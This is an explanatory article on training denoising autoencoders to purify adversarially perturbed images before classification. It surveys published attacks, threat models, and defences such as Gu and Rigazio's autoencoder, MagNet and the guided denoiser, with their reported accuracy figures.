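# Denoising autoencoders that recover adversarially perturbed inputs: combining reconstruction and prediction losses

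## Adversarial inputs, denoising autoencoders and the losses used to train them

A denoising autoencoder is a neural network that takes a corrupted input and estimates the clean original. Since 2014, researchers have placed these networks in front of classifiers to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The classifier then works on the cleaned input instead of the attacker's version. Any model that cleans inputs in this way is called a purifier.

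The natural way to train a denoising autoencoder is with a reconstruction loss, which penalises the distance between its output and the clean input. The classifier often still gets the recovered input wrong, so many designs add a prediction loss, a penalty on the classifier's output for that input. The added loss may improve accuracy under attack, but it may also reduce accuracy on unattacked inputs or recovery fidelity (how close the recovered input is to the clean one, in pixels or by an image-similarity score). These effects depend on the exact loss and on what the attacker knows, and papers use different terms for both.

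### How an attacker finds a bad input

An image classifier F takes a list x of pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs one raw score, called a logit, per class. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A loss L(F(x), y) measures how badly the output fits the true label y. For classification, this loss is nearly always cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that F assigns to y.

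*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which an input x′ is an adversarial example for x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong, where D is a distance measure and ε is a small limit. The common choice for images is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 means that no value changes by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which permits a large change to a few pixels. A suitable ε depends on the data. An ε of 0.25 obviously damages a photograph, but people can still read handwritten digits easily at that level because the digits are almost pure black and white.

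The cheapest standard attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, positive where raising that value would raise the loss and negative where it would lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack needs only one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, the attack at ε = 0.25 gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network one of 89.4%. At ε = 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, it changed the GoogLeNet classifier's label for a photograph.

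Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Suppose a score is the dot product of the input with a weight vector of n entries whose average size is m, and each input value can change by at most ε. A perturbation of size ε that matches the sign of every weight changes the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays fixed. In a made-up example with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the score moves by 3.92. If the sign of each pixel's change were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.14, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives the same square-root ratio for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat. Random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change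 the class, where d is the number of input values. For a 32×32 colour image, that factor is roughly 55.

One step along the gradient is a crude way to maximise a curved function. Projected gradient descent, the standard multi-step attack, takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the yardstick for the field:

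xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(xᵗ), y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the result back to the nearest point within the limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the limit and may restart many times. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 random restarts on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find inputs with much higher loss than projected gradient descent does. The experiments support this conjecture well, but no theorem rules out a rare input with much higher loss.

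Work on purifiers also uses two ℓ2 attacks. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) applies a one-step attack to a network that chooses radio beams. The attack scales the gradient g to length ε, keeping its direction, and adds it to the input, so that x′ = x + ε·g/‖g‖₂. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the shortest perturbation δ that works, with no fixed limit on its length, by minimising ‖δ‖₂ + c·f(x + δ) while keeping pixel values valid. The function f is negative exactly when the classifier outputs the wrong class that the attacker wants, and the constant c sets the weight of f relative to the length of δ.

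### Encoder, decoder and denoising

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps an input to an internal code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to something of the input's shape. In the version that Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, start from, each half is a single layer:

h = s(Wx + b),  z = s(Vh + c)

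with s the sigmoid function, W and V weight matrices, and b and c bias vectors. Training adjusts all four to bring the output z close to x, under squared error or cross-entropy. If h has as many entries as x, the network can score perfectly by copying, and it learns nothing of interest. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck: a code much smaller than the input, so that the network has to keep the regularities and drop the rest.

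Vincent and colleagues instead corrupted x at random to get x̃, fed x̃ to the encoder, and trained the network to output the clean x. In their experiments, they set a fixed share of the pixels, chosen at random, to zero. Copying the input no longer reproduces the target, so the bottleneck becomes optional. They wanted to learn useful features for the layers of a deep classifier, and they corrupted inputs only during training. They note that other researchers had used autoencoders for denoising as early as 1987. A purifier runs the same kind of network at test time, on inputs that someone else has corrupted, and is used for its output image rather than its features.

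That change of use makes the bottleneck a drawback. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) observe in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* that, on harder images, a narrow code blurs the output and lowers the classifier's accuracy even on clean images, which limits how accurate the defence can be under attack. They switched to a U-net, an encoder and decoder with extra connections that carry fine detail from each encoder layer to the decoder layer of the same resolution.

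### What squared error teaches the network

Suppose a denoiser r has unlimited capacity and data, and training minimises the expected squared error ‖r(x̃) − x‖². Fix one corrupted input x̃. Many clean inputs could have produced it, some more plausibly than others; let m be their average, weighted by plausibility. For any output c that the network might give,

E[‖x − c‖² | x̃] = E[‖x − m‖² | x̃] + ‖m − c‖²

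because the cross term averages to zero. The first part does not depend on c. The best output is therefore c = m, the conditional average E[x | x̃].

Squared error trains a denoiser to output the average of the plausible clean images, which may not itself be a plausible image. If a smudged digit is a 3 with probability 0.4 and an 8 with probability 0.6, the strokes that only the 8 has come out at 60% of full ink, a grey that appears in neither digit. Absolute error gives the median of each pixel instead, which would produce the 8 in this case. But each pixel's median is taken separately, so the pixels are not guaranteed to be consistent with one another.

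With Gaussian noise the average takes a more informative form. Let x̃ = x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² in every pixel, let p be the density of clean data and q the density of noisy data. The derivation is short, and *Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) sets it out in full. Differentiating q(x̃) = ∫ p(x̃ | x) p(x) dx gives

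σ² ∇q(x̃) = ∫ (x − x̃) p(x̃ | x) p(x) dx

and dividing both sides by q(x̃) turns the right-hand side into an average over the clean inputs compatible with x̃:

σ² ∇log q(x̃) = E[x | x̃] − x̃

The ideal denoiser computes r(x̃) = x̃ + σ² ∇log q(x̃), which moves the noisy input x̃ in the direction in which the density of the noisy data, q, rises fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents this result as Tweedie's formula, the basis of today's diffusion image generators. Alain and Bengio (2012) had already proved the version relevant to autoencoders in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*. As σ shrinks, the clean density p can replace q, giving r(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) plus an error that vanishes faster than σ². This formula expresses Vincent and colleagues' earlier picture, in which clean data lie near a thin curved surface and the denoiser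 moves stray points back towards it.

A denoiser also alters clean inputs, as a one-dimensional example shows. If clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise has variance 0.25, the formula gives r(x̃) = 0.8·x̃. An input of 1.0 becomes 0.8 even if it was clean, because the denoiser treats every input as noisy. A deployed purifier receives mostly unattacked inputs, and it shrinks all of them towards typical values in this way.

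### Why a chosen perturbation breaks the assumption

Tweedie's formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the clean input. An attacker's perturbation is neither. The attacker computes it from the input and the classifier's gradients, choosing it to align with directions in which the classifier is sensitive. Random noise with mean zero has an expected dot product of zero with any such direction, so training on random noise rarely includes perturbations like the attacker's.

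In an experiment on a classifier rather than a denoiser, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise gave almost no protection against adversarial perturbations, even though the noise was as large at each pixel, or nearly so. A network trained on digits without noise misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient-sign examples. The error rate was 86.2% when the same kind of network was trained with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and 90.4% when it was trained with uniform random noise. Training on the attack itself reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

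One remedy is to train the denoiser on attacked inputs. The uphill formula then no longer holds, but the best output under squared error is still the conditional average, provided the corruption follows a fixed distribution. An attacker can break that condition by switching to a different attack, which changes which clean inputs are compatible with a given x′. An attacker who can study the denoiser can also search for the point within the limit where it performs worst, and that point may have almost no weight in the training average. *Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) notes that the original theoretical result may also fail far from the data, because training rarely samples points there. Noise with a larger variance covers more of that region but blurs the density from which the network learns.

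Even when the denoising autoencoder's output is very close to the clean input, the classifier can still misclassify it, because small remaining errors may grow as they pass through the classifier's layers.

### One loss with four terms

Nearly every training scheme for these purifiers is a special case of one weighted sum. Write r for the purifier, x for a clean input, x′ for its attacked version, D for a distance between inputs, and P for a penalty that compares the classifier's output with a target t:

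Loss = a·D(r(x′), x) + b·D(r(x), x) + c·P(F(r(x′)), t) + d·P(F(r(x)), t)

The weights a, b, c and d are zero or positive, and setting some of them to zero gives the simpler designs.

| Term | Name | What it permits when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| D(r(x′), x) | attacked reconstruction | arbitrary changes to unattacked inputs |
| D(r(x), x) | clean reconstruction | plain copying, with no protection at all |
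| P(F(r(x′)), t) | attacked prediction | an output that looks nothing like x |
| P(F(r(x)), t) | clean prediction | plain copying, if F is already right |

The last column shows why the terms are combined. Prediction terms don't measure what the purifier's output looks like, so any pattern that makes F output the target can minimize them. A purifier trained on attacked prediction alone is in effect a set of extra classifier layers with an image-shaped intermediate output. Reconstruction terms penalize a pixel error according to its size, whether or not it affects F's output. The two kinds of term share a minimum only if the purifier can recover x exactly and F classifies x as the target. The conditional average implies that exact recovery is usually impossible, in which case the weights on the terms determine which kind of error the purifier makes.

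The target t can also take several forms. The most direct is the true label y, with cross-entropy as the penalty. This requires labelled data and can train the purifier to correct mistakes that F makes on clean inputs. Using the class that F assigns to the clean input requires no labels, but preserves F's mistakes. Logits carry more information because they include a score for every class, and features, the activations of an earlier layer of the classifier, carry even more. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, defined separate versions using the true label, the logits and the features. For the last two, the penalty is ‖f(r(x′)) − f(x)‖₁, the summed absolute difference between the activations f of one chosen layer on the recovered and the clean input. They argue that features give richer guidance, while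 logits are closer to the classifier's decision.

Two choices remain once the weights and targets are set. The first is whether training updates only the purifier r or also the classifier F. If F is frozen, the gradient of a prediction term passes back through F but changes only r, and the purifier can in principle serve other classifiers. If F is trained too, it can adapt to any blur or shift the purifier introduces, and any gain must then be attributed to the two models together.

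The other choice is where x′ comes from. The cheap option is to attack F once and store the results. The expensive option is to attack the whole chain of r followed by F afresh at every training step, which follows the min-max scheme that Mądry and colleagues set out for classifiers:

minimise over the model's parameters: E[ max over allowed δ of L(F(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. With a purifier r, F(r(x + δ)) replaces F(x + δ). Li and colleagues put the usual overhead of such training at 10 to 30 times the computation needed for ordinary training.

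### What the attacker knows, and which accuracy counts

In an oblivious attack, the attacker has full access to the classifier F but does not know that a purifier r processes its inputs first, and so computes the gradient of L(F(x), y). In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to both and computes the gradient of L(F(r(x)), y). In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to the internals of neither. Li and colleagues simulate a black-box attack by querying the defended system, training a substitute model on its outputs and attacking the substitute. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer between models that perform the same task.

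Papers use different names for attacks that target the classifier and ignore the defence. Liao and colleagues call their results "white-box" but concede in a footnote that the proper word is "oblivious". Khan and colleagues call the same setting "semi-white box". *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) calls it a "preprocessor-blind attack", the weakest of those it lists. *Keep It Real* (2025) classes it as "black-box", even though the attacker may use the classifier's gradients, and reserves "gray-box" for an attacker who can run the defence but cannot differentiate through it. Li and colleagues complain that many papers claim white-box results but report only oblivious ones. Readers therefore have to check which function the attacker differentiated instead of relying on the name.

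Researchers disagree about how much an oblivious result is worth. Carlini and colleagues call it "an absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying such an attacker. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should work even when the adversary knows how it works. Liao and colleagues, however, consider white-box attacks unlikely in practical systems, and Khan and colleagues make a similar point about radio networks. But these arguments support black-box testing better than oblivious testing. An attacker who queries the defended system sees the purifier's effect in the outputs, whereas an oblivious attacker knows the classifier fully but nothing about the purifier. That combination is realistic mainly where a well-known public classifier sits behind a private purifier.

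*FlowPure* (2025) reports substantial robustness against attackers who are unaware of its purifier, with no loss of accuracy on clean images for some variants. When the attackers had full access, robust accuracy dropped sharply for every purifier compared. The paper questions whether this white-box test should remain the main benchmark. That is a fair question about deployment, but accuracy against unaware attackers still does not measure worst-case robustness.

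Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets right after they pass through the purifier, and it should be compared with the accuracy of the same classifier without the purifier. Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked inputs, and it can be interpreted only alongside the attack, the limit on perturbation size and the attacker's knowledge. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, since a stronger attack could cause more errors. Carlini and colleagues stress that this true worst case is usually intractable to compute.

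Some purifiers contain random or non-differentiable steps that can make attacks fail by spoiling the gradient, without removing the adversarial examples. This problem is known as gradient masking, and an attacker can often get around it by approximating the gradient. According to Lamb and colleagues, a white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box one, and many small steps should do more damage than a single large one. If either check fails, the attack is probably weak.

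## Reconstruction loss alone: Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder on handwritten digits

Autoencoders were first used as purifiers on handwritten digits. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) put an autoencoder in front of four MNIST classifiers and trained it with a reconstruction loss alone. The autoencoder removed nearly all the errors caused by an attacker who didn't know about it. But an attacker who targeted the autoencoder and classifier together needed a smaller perturbation than one who targeted the classifier alone.

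### The attack and the training data

Gu and Rigazio took their attack from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. The attack looks for a short perturbation δ that makes the classifier F output a chosen wrong label l, by minimising

c·‖δ‖₂ + L(F(x + δ), l)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the best constant c for each image. To save computation, Gu and Rigazio fixed one c per classifier, choosing it to keep the perturbations as small as possible while the error rate stayed above 99%.

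Both papers report the size of a perturbation as its distortion, which Szegedy and colleagues define as the root-mean-square change per pixel:

distortion = √( Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n ), with n = 784 pixels

Gu and Rigazio print the distortion formula without the square root, but their values make sense only with it. They report 0.084 for one network. If that were a mean square, the root-mean-square change would be 0.29, five times what Szegedy and colleagues measured on a similar network. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reran the original attack on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and found a mean distortion of 0.089, close to the 0.087 that Gu and Rigazio reported for the same layer sizes.

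Two of the four classifiers were fully connected networks, with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each. The third used 400 autoencoder features as input, and the fourth was a convolutional network. The attack raised the error rate of all four to between 99.6% and 100%.

Gu and Rigazio first tried simpler remedies than an autoencoder. Blurring every image with a 5-pixel kernel reduced the 100-unit network's error on attacked digits from 99.9% to 43.5%, but raised its error on clean digits from 1.8% to 2.6%. Adding Gaussian noise also recovered some digits, but neither method brought the error close to its level on clean digits. They concluded that the regions where a classifier goes wrong are fairly large, since random noise often fails to move an image out of them.

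Their autoencoder had layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units, so it compressed each digit to 128 numbers. It learned to map attacked digits from the training set to the originals, and clean digits to themselves. In the notation of the four-term loss, this is

Loss = a·D(r(x′), x) + b·D(r(x), x)

with both prediction weights at zero. Gu and Rigazio specify neither the distance D nor the weights. They included the clean term so that the autoencoder would preserve digits that nobody had attacked. It also made it possible to chain several autoencoders, because a digit that one of them had already cleaned should pass through the next unchanged.

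### What the autoencoder recovered

The table gives error rates on test digits. The column for training on attacks gives the rates for an autoencoder trained on attacks against the same classifier it was protecting.

| Classifier | Clean digits, no autoencoder | Clean digits, with autoencoder | Attacked digits, autoencoder trained on attacks | Attacked digits, autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) |
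|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 | 1.77% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Two layers of 200 | 1.65% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Autoencoder features | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 11.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.90% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.1% |

Error on attacked digits fell from about 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7%, while error on clean digits rose by at most about a third of a percentage point. For the 100-unit network, error was nearly the same on recovered digits (2.3%) as on clean digits that had gone through the same autoencoder (2.1%).

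The autoencoders also worked on attacks against classifiers other than the one targeted in their training data, but less well when the convolutional network was involved. When an autoencoder trained on attacks against one of the two fully connected networks was tested on the other, the error was 2.3% or 2.4%. Autoencoders trained on attacks against other classifiers left the convolutional network with errors of 7.6% to 8.3%, and the autoencoder trained on attacks against the convolutional network left the other classifiers with errors of 5.2% to 9.2%.

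Gu and Rigazio took this as a sign that adversarial noise has a simple structure. But the attacks transfer rather poorly between classifiers. When Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a network with two layers of 100 units, a network with two layers of 200 misclassified only 6.6% of them. If the perturbations are that specific to a classifier, the autoencoder may have learned less about them than about what clean digits look like.

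The version trained on Gaussian noise supports this reading, because it was trained without adversarial examples and still removed most of the errors. Gu and Rigazio describe it as almost as good as the version trained on attacks, but it left two to four times as many errors. Noise with σ = 0.1 is about as large as the attacks, whose average distortions ran from 0.084 to 0.098. With σ = 0.5, the errors rose to between 10.0% and 16.3%. Training on random noise had done little for Goodfellow and colleagues' classifiers. It helped more here at least partly because the attack was oblivious, so nobody had searched for perturbations that this denoiser fails to remove.

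MNIST also makes the task easy, because a faint perturbation stands out against near-black-and-white digits. In a small test, Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, set every pixel above 30% brightness to white and the rest to black. The classifier then got 91% of fast-gradient-sign examples right at ε = 0.1, compared with 84% when a denoising autoencoder with a 16-number code cleaned the images instead. With thresholding, accuracy fell to 5% at ε = 0.3, whereas with the autoencoder it was 65% on a set of projected gradient descent attacks with ε = 0.1 and 0.3. The autoencoder lowered accuracy on clean images from 98% to 95%.

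### Attacking the autoencoder and classifier together

Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and classifier as one deeper network, ran a white-box attack on it, and found new adversarial examples with much less distortion. The last column is for the Deep Contractive Network, which they proposed as an alternative.

| Classifier | Distortion needed, classifier alone | With autoencoder | As a Deep Contractive Network |
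|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

An attacker who knew about the autoencoder needed 41% to 60% less distortion to fool the defended system than to fool the undefended one.

A linear approximation shows how this can happen. Let m be the lead of the correct class's score over the next-highest score, and g the gradient of that lead with respect to the classifier's input. The shortest perturbation that erases the lead has length m/‖g‖. With an autoencoder in front, a perturbation δ reaches the classifier as roughly Jδ, where the matrix J holds the derivatives of the autoencoder's outputs with respect to its inputs, and the shortest perturbation has length m/‖Jᵀg‖. If clean digits pass through almost unchanged, m and g stay about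 the same, so a drop from 0.084 to 0.049 means that the autoencoder amplifies small changes in directions that affect the lead, making ‖Jᵀg‖ about 1.7 times ‖g‖. For the convolutional network the factor is 2.5.

The reconstruction loss does little to prevent this. It constrains the autoencoder's output only at the clean digits and their attacked versions in the training set. The input space has 784 dimensions, so the output can still change steeply in most directions around a digit without raising the training loss.

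Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has more "blind-spots" in classification because it was trained without the classification objective. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a possible explanation and did not test it by adding a prediction loss to the same autoencoder. The version trained on Gaussian noise had the same weakness, which they attribute to imperfect training. Adding a prediction loss on a fixed set of attacked digits might not have been enough, since it would also leave most directions of perturbation unchecked.

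### The Deep Contractive Network

The solution that Gu and Rigazio propose has no autoencoder in front. They train the classifier itself, end to end, to respond less to small changes in its input. The idea comes from the contractive autoencoder, which adds to its reconstruction loss a penalty on the derivatives of the hidden code with respect to the input. For a classifier with output y and target t, the ideal loss over the training examples would be

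Σ [ L(t, y) + λ·‖∂y/∂x‖ ]

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing these derivatives through the whole network during training is expensive, so Gu and Rigazio penalise each layer separately:

Σ [ L(t, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ·‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖ ]

Here h₀ is the input, the last h is the output, and j runs over the layers. By the chain rule, ∂y/∂x is the product of the layers' derivative matrices, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Making every layer less sensitive therefore limits the sensitivity of the whole network. The layer-wise version is cruder because it also penalises changes in one layer that later layers would have ignored. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a tension between the two parts of the loss, because classification requires the network to keep useful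 information about the input while the penalty encourages it to discard information.

The penalty raised the distortion that the attacker needed by between 8% and 27%. It also raised clean error by up to half a percentage point, from 1.8% to 2.3% for the 100-unit network. The attack still succeeded on every digit, and a simpler method gave much of the same gain. For the 200-unit network, training with Gaussian noise in all layers raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, while the contractive penalty raised it to 0.102, both with a clean error of 2.0%. Combining the penalty with Gaussian noise in only the input layer raised the distortion to 0.108, with a clean error of 2.2%.

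In December 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that no model had yet resisted adversarial perturbations while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that researchers have since introduced many attacks stronger than the one Gu and Rigazio used.

### MagNet and the attacks that defeated it

Three years later, Meng and Chen returned to the separate autoencoder with *MagNet* (2017). They trained this autoencoder, which they call the reformer, to reconstruct normal images without using any adversarial examples, so that the defence would not depend on a particular attack. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they added light Gaussian noise to the training inputs. Detectors first reject inputs that look abnormal, for instance because an autoencoder reconstructs them badly, and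 the reformer cleans the rest before classification.

On CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's output probabilities before and after reconstruction and rejects the input if they differ too much. A prediction loss makes the same kind of comparison, but Meng and Chen used the comparison only to filter inputs at test time, not to train the autoencoder.

MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Against oblivious attacks, it scored at least 92.0% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10. These scores count a rejected adversarial example as a correct answer, so they are not robust accuracy in the usual sense. This is why MagNet could score 100% on fast-gradient-sign examples at ε = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, even though the classifier gets only 90.6% of clean images right.

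Meng and Chen did not expect their defense to withstand white-box attacks. With the detectors removed, a Carlini–Wagner attack computed through one of their CIFAR-10 reformers reduced accuracy with that reformer to 0.1% or less. They therefore trained eight reformers and picked one at random for each use. On adversarial examples made for one reformer, the others kept over 90% accuracy, and the random choice scored about 81%. That is roughly the accuracy to expect if an attack defeats only the reformer it was made for, so the protection depended on attacks failing to transfer between reformers.

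Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that such attacks can transfer. They assumed an attacker who knows how MagNet works but does not have the defender's trained autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for perturbations that fooled the classifier through all of them and got past the detectors. These attacks succeeded against the defender's system 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

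Unlike Gu and Rigazio's attack in 2014, Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet needed more distortion than an attack on the bare classifier. The mean ℓ2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. But this attack also had to evade detectors and work against unknown autoencoders, which the 2014 attack did not, so the increase is weak evidence that MagNet's reformer lacks the flaw Gu and Rigazio found.

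Carlini and Wagner measured recovery fidelity directly for APE-GAN, a similar purifier trained on fast-gradient-sign examples against a second network trained to tell cleaned images from real ones. A white-box attack succeeded every time. The mean distance from the clean images was 4.3 for the attacked inputs and 5.8 for the purifier's outputs, so the purifier made the perturbation larger. The linear approximation suggests the same kind of amplification for Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder.

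An attacker unaware of MagNet could still beat it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the classifier alone with a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The variant adds a penalty β·‖δ‖₁ on the summed absolute change, which leaves unimportant pixels untouched and concentrates the perturbation in the rest. About 90% of these examples got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary attack. Lu and colleagues trained their own copies of MagNet and could not reproduce its published performance, so weaker copies may explain some of the attack's success. This does not affect the comparison between the two attacks, because both were run on the same copies.

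### An object detector under procedural noise

Researchers still propose purifiers trained on reconstruction alone. In December 2025, Song, Kim and colleagues, in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, put a small convolutional autoencoder in front of YOLOv5, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects in photographs. They trained the autoencoder with squared error on 18,135 clean images of vehicle scenes. Their training keeps only the clean reconstruction term of the four-term loss, and copying the input unchanged minimises that term.

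The architecture also does little to stop the network from copying its input. The encoder halves the width and height of a 400×400 colour image but produces 32 channels, so the code holds 1.28 million numbers, compared with 480,000 in the input. Any removal of the perturbation has to come from detail that the network happens to lose.

The perturbation was Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique that draws natural-looking textures by assigning random directions to the points of a grid and blending smoothly between them. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, had shown that such patterns, generated from four parameters, can fool image models badly. Three quarters of their random Perlin patterns at least halved the score of an earlier YOLO version. Because the noise is generated without using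 the model, it is a weaker test than an oblivious attack, in which the attacker uses the classifier's gradients.

Song and colleagues measured mean average precision, a standard detection score between 0 and 1. The main version averages the score over several thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one. The other two fix the threshold at 50% or 75%.

| Required overlap | Clean images, no autoencoder | Perlin noise | Perlin noise, then autoencoder |
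|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged from 50% to 95% | 0.289 | 0.164 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.486 | 0.278 | 0.308 |
| 75% | 0.300 | 0.168 | 0.160 |

Song and colleagues report a 3.7% recovery on the main score, measured relative to the attacked score. The noise had lowered the score by 0.125, and the autoencoder restored 0.006 of that, or about 5%. At 50% overlap it restored about 14% of the drop. At 75% overlap it lowered the score further, which they attribute to fine detail lost in reconstruction, since precise boxes depend on sharp edges. They did not report scores for clean images passed through the autoencoder, so how much it degrades performance on unattacked inputs is unknown.

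Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither gradient-based attacks nor an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. A few months earlier, *Keep It Real* had criticised robustness papers for often making no honest effort to attack their own defence. For future work, Song and colleagues suggest a deeper autoencoder and a loss on the detector's internal representations, modelled on the one Liao and colleagues used for image classifiers in 2017.

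## Replacing the pixel loss with a prediction loss: the guided denoiser on ImageNet

Song and colleagues hope to adapt a loss that Liao and colleagues used on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Liao's group first trained a denoiser on pixel error alone. It removed most of a large perturbation, but the classifier did no better on the cleaned images than on the attacked ones. They then replaced the pixel error with a loss based on the classifier's response to the denoiser's output, and trained the same network again. Under oblivious attacks at ε = 16/255, accuracy was 13.8% with the pixel loss and 69.2% with a loss on the logits. When other researchers attacked the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

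### The network and its four losses

The denoiser is a U-net. It takes an attacked image x′, estimates the perturbation n(x′) and subtracts it:

r(x′) = x′ − n(x′)

An estimate of zero leaves the image unchanged, so the network never has to reconstruct the whole image. The encoder has five blocks of 3×3 convolutions, and the last four each halve the width and height. The decoder restores the resolution in four steps. For comparison, Liao and colleagues turned the U-net into an ordinary convolutional denoising autoencoder with a bottleneck by removing the connections between encoder and decoder and having the network output the whole image.

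They kept the classifier, a pretrained network called Inception v3, frozen throughout. With φ for the activations of its last convolutional layer, and F and L as before, the four losses are

- pixel: ‖r(x′) − x‖₁
- feature: ‖φ(r(x′)) − φ(x)‖₁
- logit: ‖F(r(x′)) − F(x)‖₁
- label: L(F(r(x′)), y)

Each of the four losses uses a single term from the four-term sum. The pixel loss uses the attacked reconstruction term, and the other three use the attacked prediction term with different targets. Liao and colleagues call the denoiser trained with the pixel loss a "pixel guided denoiser" and shorten it to PGD, which is also the usual abbreviation for projected gradient descent.

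The feature loss is stricter than the logit loss because Inception v3 averages each feature map over all positions before it computes the logits. Moving a feature to another part of the image therefore changes φ but not F.

### Training and test attacks

Liao and colleagues built the training set from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 per class. They attacked each one in seven ways, which gave 210,000 attacked images. Four attacks used the fast gradient sign method, one each against Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2, a ResNet, and all three networks combined. The other three repeated the gradient step two, four or eight times against the combined networks. For each image, the researchers drew ε at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16, on the 0-to-255 scale.

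These seven sets make up all 210,000 images, so the denoiser was never trained on an unattacked photograph. The weakest attacks probably substituted for clean images, since a change of 1/255 leaves an image nearly clean.

For testing, they attacked 10,000 other photographs at ε = 4 and ε = 16. The oblivious test used two attacks that also appear in the training set, the fast gradient sign method against Inception v3 and the four-step attack against the three networks. The transfer test used the same two methods against Inception v4, which none of the training attacks had targeted. None of these attacks is strong by later standards. Even at ε = 16, the undefended classifier got 14.4% of the images in the oblivious test right.

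The table gives accuracy with Inception v3 as the classifier. The last row is for a version of Inception v3 that had ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacks computed on several networks.

| Defence | Clean | Oblivious, ε = 4 | Oblivious, ε = 16 | Transfer, ε = 4 | Transfer, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Bottleneck autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 55.9% | 48.8% |
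| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
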